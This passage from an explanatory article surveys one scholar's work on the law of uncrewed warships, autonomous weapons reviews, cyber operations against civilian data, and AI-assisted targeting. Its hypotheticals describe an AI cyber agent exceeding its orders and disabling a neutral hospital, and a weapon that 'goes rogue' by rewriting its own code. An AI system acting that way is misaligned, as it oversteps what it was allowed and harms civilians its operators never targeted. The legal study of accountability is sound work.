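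His views on immunity and on warships are in some tension. If a foreign warship ignores the coastal state's laws on passage through the territorial sea and refuses a request to comply, Article 30 of UNCLOS allows that state to require it to leave, but the treaty does not mention destroying it. If uncrewed craft qualify more readily as warships, they have a stronger claim to the same restraint.

### Working with allies

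Massingham and McKenzie's 2023 article discusses the AUKUS security pact, which covers nuclear-powered submarines and other new military technology. According to the abstract, international law places significant constraints on sharing nuclear technology but barely addresses the sharing of autonomous craft, quantum sensors or cyber tools.

The authors see more legal danger when states operate together. A state that helps another break international law can be responsible for its part in the breach. If an Australian craft finds a target and an American ship attacks it unlawfully, Australia may be responsible for the help it gave. Partners may also have different legal obligations, or interpret the same obligation differently, which makes a joint operation hard to plan.

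The partners have continued to cooperate on this technology, announcing a project on uncrewed undersea vehicles on 30 May 2026. Mako argues in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* that even limited confidence-building measures could reduce the risk that states misread these vehicles in peacetime.

### Putting national views on record

McKenzie's article in The Conversation appeared the day after the Australian government announced plans for six "optionally crewed" naval vessels. The navy could avoid some of the legal doubt by putting sailors on board before a conflict. Even *From technology to law* accepts that a vessel can be a warship when the only people on board are operating its guns. The doubt returns whenever the vessels sail without a crew, and the ability to do that is one of the main reasons for buying them.

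McKenzie worried that states would take greater risks with uncrewed ships. He found it easier to imagine the United States sending an uncrewed fleet close to the Chinese coast than a crewed one. Amending UNCLOS would be the neatest solution, but he thought there was little chance that all 169 parties would agree, so he urged Australia and other states to say publicly what they think uncrewed vessels may do. Such statements help form customary international law, which develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires.

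Two of Australia's allies had already taken a position. The US Navy's 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations states that "Warships may be remotely commanded, crewed, and operated." In November 2021, the British Ministry of Defence favoured accepting that Article 29 applies to uncrewed military vessels, according to Marine Technology News (2025). In a more cautious report on UNCLOS, the House of Lords noted that no international regulation covered whether such vessels can be warships and called for work with like-minded partners.

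Australia's position is less clear. Its Naval Classification Manual places remote and autonomous systems among "naval vessels", a category that also includes ships not designed for combat. This supports McKenzie's view that these systems are ships but leaves open whether they can be warships. *From technology to law* cites no other Australian statement on the question and says the manual alone is not enough to show Australia's practice.

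*From technology to law* also calls on states to publish their legal views. McKenzie wants them to do so to help the law keep up with the technology, while this article urges them to speak up before the largest navies settle the matter. It predicts that other maritime powers will follow the United States in treating uncrewed craft as warships.

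## Responsibility for autonomous weapons, cyber operations and AI-assisted targeting

Much of McKenzie's other work is about who should answer for harm caused by new military technology. It covers the criminal liability of the people who use the technology and the responsibility of the states they serve. For example, if the software on an uncrewed warship mistakes a trawler for an enemy patrol boat and sinks it, the warship's legal status does not show who should answer for the deaths.

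### Weapons reviews as evidence

Critics of autonomous weapons fear that one could cause what looks like a war crime without anyone being liable. In *Testing knowledge*, Massingham and McKenzie (2021) look to weapons reviews for part of the answer (the University of Queensland dates the chapter to 2022). Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

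A review of a conventional weapon records facts such as its range, effects and failure rate. In *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, a chapter summary, Massingham and McKenzie say a review of an autonomous weapon would also have to cover the data used to program or train the system, how predictable it is, and any evidence that it changes through learning. They think the review should establish whether military personnel can use the weapon lawfully, because personnel choose to use it, and that it matters little whether the machine can "apply" the law.

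They also point out that no body of law deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general rules apply. Governments have long discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

The state of mind that the Rome Statute requires makes prosecution difficult. Generally, the accused must have intended the prohibited result or known that it was "virtually certain" to follow. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough.

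In a hypothetical case, a drone finds and attacks armoured vehicles on its own. According to its review, the software mistook ambulances for armoured vehicles in 3 per cent of trials in clear weather and 95 per cent in heavy dust. A commander who has read the review launches the drone on a clear day over a road that ambulances sometimes use, and it destroys an ambulance. The commander knowingly took this risk, but that is recklessness at most, and the ICC could not convict on that basis.

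If the commander instead launches the drone in a dust storm, knowing that the only vehicles on the road are ambulances, a prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain of the result. The review would prove what the commander knew about the drone, but the prosecutor would need other evidence, such as intelligence reports, to prove what the commander knew about the road.

The prosecutor must also show that the review's findings reached the commander. Massingham and McKenzie accept that not everyone who uses a weapon will see all the technical detail. They want armed forces to record who received which information and to make those records available to investigators. If the finding about dust was never sent outside the procurement office, it is not evidence of the commander's intent. A review can also help the defence, for instance if it found no serious fault and the commander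 relied on it.

The proposal is sensible, but it closes only part of the gap. Massingham and McKenzie concede that it would be very difficult to prosecute anyone over a weapon that had "gone rogue" by rewriting its own code, because its user may not have foreseen what it would do. The proposal also depends on states to produce the evidence, but Article 36 does not require them to publish their reviews, and a government that expects a review to be used against its own officers has a reason to keep it vague.

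A known fault can also endanger the state's own soldiers and so raise issues under the workplace safety laws that McKenzie wrote about in 2022. One section of the Work Health and Safety Act (Australian Government, 2024) binds the Commonwealth, and another prevents the Act from prejudicing Australia's defence. The Act also makes it an offence for someone with a safety duty to recklessly expose a person to a risk of death or serious injury. An officer who ignored the drone's faults during training in Queensland could therefore face a charge based on recklessness, which would not be enough at the ICC. University of Queensland's *The law when putting autonomous military platforms on a shopping list* adds that many health and safety limits on testing and training will remain even if Australian policy becomes more favourable to autonomy.

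### Destroying civilian data

In 2021 McKenzie published "Cyber Operations against Civilian Data", an article on whether the war crimes provisions that protect objects and property also protect information. If military hackers erased a city's land and pension records during a war, for example, the computers would still work, but thousands of people could no longer prove that they owned their homes.

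The Rome Statute makes it a crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilian objects. In *Data as an object in IHL*, an episode of the podcast Law and the Future of War, Massingham interviewed McKenzie about why the terms "attack" and "object" are a poor fit for hacking that affects only data. Both words seem to assume something physical. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence", but hackers who damage only data break nothing physical.

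UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that after more than a decade of multilateral talks, states still disagree about what counts as an attack and whether data is an object.

At an online meeting in November 2020, McKenzie presented the subject as a problem about the principle of legality, which also shaped his book on the settlements. Under that principle, judges may interpret an old word to cover a new thing, but they may not extend a crime by analogy. A prosecutor could argue that an "object" is anything of value that an enemy can destroy, and that erasing the only copy of a land register does the same harm as burning it. The defence would reply that this comparison is an analogy of the kind the Rome Statute forbids. The defence has the stronger argument, because the meaning of "object" is so uncertain and ambiguity favours the accused.

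A charge of destroying the enemy's property may be more promising. That crime does not depend on the words "attack" or "object", although the prosecutor would have to show that military necessity did not justify the destruction. The court would still have to decide whether data is property. Many legal systems treat intangible things such as shares and debts as property, but they differ in how they treat information. McKenzie's subtitle refers to both protected objects and property, so he evidently considered both charges. The podcast's notes do not give his conclusion on either.

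Völkerrechtsblog's *Attacking through or against data* cites McKenzie for the approach of treating data, or the system that stores it, as a target in its own right. The post gives more weight to the effects on people. If hackers alter a hospital's dosage records and patients die, a prosecutor can treat the operation as an attack on the patients and the data as the means. According to the post, operations with no real-life consequences are rare and seldom serious enough for the ICC. It also cites McKenzie's article when discussing seriousness.

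The loss of land and pension records is harder to classify because the consequences are serious but nobody is physically hurt. If more cases like this arise, the argument about data itself will matter more than the post suggests.

The ICC's prosecutors have begun to prepare for cyber cases. The Office of the Prosecutor's *Policy on Cyber Enabled Crimes* (2025), which the office circulated as a draft for public comment, discusses how people might commit genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes by cyber means. The policy can guide prosecutors' choices, but it does not bind the judges who interpret the crimes.

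### Protecting digital infrastructure

McKenzie reads the law more broadly when it concerns states' duties to protect their own civilians. *Taking care against the computer*, McKenzie and Massingham's summary of their 2021 article, focuses on the defender's duties under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, such as keeping military targets away from populated areas.

The heading of Article 58 refers to attacks, but its last paragraph refers to dangers from "military operations". McKenzie and Massingham favour the wider reading, under which states must prepare for hostile operations that cause no physical damage. They reason that an enemy can disable a computer system without breaking the hardware. On this view, the city in the example should have had some protection for its records, even if erasing them was neither an attack nor a war crime. The two articles are consistent, because Article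 58 sets duties for states and does not define a crime.

McKenzie and Massingham apply the rule about populated areas just as flexibly. They see nothing in its wording that excludes a crowded computer network or radio frequency, although its drafters had tanks and soldiers in mind.

The simplest precaution would be to run military and civilian communications on separate networks, which would also make it easier for an automated cyber weapon to recognise a valid target. McKenzie and Massingham admit that complete separation is sometimes impossible, especially for radio, so they ask states to identify which systems they can safely isolate. They also propose "digital markings" that would identify a system as protected to hostile code, much as a red cross on the roof identifies a hospital to a pilot. States need to build in these measures beforehand, since a cyber operation may leave almost no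 time to react.

Separation seems more dependable than marking. A marking protects a hospital only if the attacker wants to obey the law, and it could help a criminal gang find hospitals to extort. A state might also put a false marking on a military server.

After attacks in 2026 on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, some banks reported outages and Amazon advised customers to move their operations elsewhere, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). A strike on a building is an attack however the law treats data, but its lawfulness is harder to judge when armed forces and banks use the same building. An attacker must show that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, and UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* maintains that this assessment should not depend on whether backup systems exist. *Clouds of war* also applies the defender's duty of precaution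 to digital infrastructure, which supports McKenzie and Massingham's view that a state should think about separating military and civilian uses before a war begins.

### When a state's software causes the harm

McKenzie and Samuli Haataja, who specialises in international law and cyber operations, wrote a 2025 chapter, "'The computer did it, not me!'", about the allocation of international legal responsibility for autonomous cyber capabilities that use AI. This software can carry out some or all of a cyber operation without a person directing each step.

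In a hypothetical case, an army's cyber unit releases an AI agent with orders to disable an enemy's radar. The agent finds that the radar shares some software with a hospital in a neutral country, exploits a flaw in that software, and shuts down both.

The first step is attribution, which asks whether the conduct counts as the state's own. The Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of legal scenarios, explains that a state answers for:

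- its own organs, such as the armed forces
- people or bodies that exercise governmental authority
- private people or groups who act on its instructions or under its direction or control

The army's case is fairly simple because the cyber unit is an organ of the state, and a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders. The agent does not need to be a legal person, any more than a missile does, because the unit's decision to release it is already an act of the state.

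It is harder to attribute the operation to a state if a private contractor releases the agent. Unless the contractor acted on the state's instructions, the neutral country would have to prove that the state had "effective control" of the operation. The state might reply that it paid for an attack on a radar and had no control over the part of it that reached the hospital. The neutral country also has to find out who was behind the operation, and an agent that writes its own code and chooses its own route may leave little evidence of who made it.

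The second step is to establish a breach, which autonomy makes harder than the first step. The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intent, so whether the state has committed a breach depends on the rule. If the rule prohibits a result, the state breaches it when the hospital's systems go down, whatever the unit meant to do. If the rule requires reasonable care, a court has to examine how the unit tested and supervised the agent.

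International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains that an AI system's behaviour can emerge from its algorithms, training data and network conditions, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened. Cyber operations can also move too quickly for people to supervise them properly. The post notes that some scholars therefore stress objective standards. A court could ask whether a careful state would have released an AI agent with the same safeguards, without establishing why the agent chose, for example, a hospital's network.

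*Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, Haataja's sole-authored paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, takes a similarly measured view of the technology. It concludes that the central legal issues are the same as for other cyber operations, although autonomy makes them more complicated and breaches more likely. The paper covers the rules on force, self-defence, intervention and sovereignty, so it does not show what the later chapter says about responsibility.

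The title of the joint chapter quotes the excuse "The computer did it", presumably to reject it. The University of Queensland record has no abstract, and the title does not show how Haataja and McKenzie would allocate responsibility. Haataja's earlier chapter, in a 2021 book that Liivoja co-edited, dealt specifically with attribution. The new title refers to international legal responsibility as a whole, which suggests a wider scope.

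In the summary of their weapons-review chapter, Massingham and McKenzie say that humanitarian law focuses on human conduct and not on the conduct of states. This is too narrow, because the duty to review weapons falls on states, and a state may have to repair the harm to the hospital even if every member of the cyber unit acted in good faith.

### Computers and the laws of war

In most of his work, McKenzie takes a new device and asks how existing law applies to it. In *Computing the Laws of War*, an article for the *Nordic Journal of International Law*, McKenzie (2024) instead proposed studying how humanitarian law and military computers influenced each other as they developed. He borrowed this approach from science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society affect one another.

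According to the abstract, McKenzie focuses mainly on how the law developed in the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. States negotiated the first two protocols in the mid-1970s, shortly after the United States used computers to process signals from sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and direct air strikes there. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

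Rules like these give militaries reasons to use computers, which can compare images or estimate the damage from a bomb. Better computers can in turn affect what the rules require. If a system lets a headquarters check a building in five minutes instead of two days, the check becomes feasible, and an attacker may have to make it. This example is not in the abstract, but it illustrates the kind of mutual influence McKenzie describes.

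The influence of computers on the law is easier to see than the law's influence on computers. Armed forces had strong reasons, including air defence and code-breaking, to build faster computers regardless of the law. To show that the law shaped the technology, a historian would need evidence such as design documents or purchasing requirements that refer to legal duties. McKenzie makes a more modest claim in the abstract, that the approach makes the values of the laws of war clearer and helps scholars to criticise their norms and practices.

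### Software that recommends targets

The current grant project at Griffith is about decision support systems. According to CivicGraph, armed forces use these systems to help identify lawful targets and to assess whether an attack meets legal requirements such as necessity and proportionality. The project is described there as the first systematic study of how the systems have shaped the laws of war. It would extend the argument of the 2024 article. The planned results are journal articles, a book, conferences and guidelines for future regulation.

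These are plans rather than findings, although McKenzie and Liivoja's 2026 conference paper shows that work on the subject is under way. The University of Queensland lists the paper without an abstract. It is also uncertain whether the project focuses on command responsibility. AcademicJobs says it examines command responsibility in automated targeting systems, but CivicGraph's description does not mention this, and none of the twenty most recent works in the university's catalogue has the term in its title.

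Command responsibility would nevertheless be a natural topic for the project. It lets a court convict commanders who did not order a crime but failed to deal with it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the ICC can try
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly
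- the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or about to do so
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it, or to refer it to the authorities

"Should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty, so at first sight command responsibility could apply to the careless commanders whom the ordinary rule on intent leaves out.

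But the forces must first have committed a crime. Consider a system that analyses telephone records and recommends bombing a house as an enemy headquarters. An officer has forty seconds to look at the recommendation, believes it and approves the strike, which kills a family. If the officer honestly thought the house was a headquarters, approving the strike was probably not a war crime. If so, there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander could be responsible, however poorly he or she supervised the targeting.

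The ICC cannot try the software in the officer's place, because it has jurisdiction only over human beings. Judges who treated a program as a guilty subordinate would be extending the law by analogy.

Suppose instead that the officer knew that only a family lived in the house and approved the strike anyway. The officer has then committed a crime, and the next question is what the commander should have known. System records might show that officers approved nearly every recommendation within a minute. That would be good evidence of careless checking, but it would not necessarily have given the commander reason to suspect that an officer was knowingly approving strikes on civilians.

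According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, Australian commanders may have to answer for recommendations from AI systems they did not build, while fighting beside allies with their own targeting standards. They would still answer to Australian law. These commanders need to know how often a system makes mistakes and in what conditions, which is the kind of information Massingham and McKenzie want weapons reviews to record. But a system that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, or as a means or method of warfare, in which case Article 36 would not require a review.
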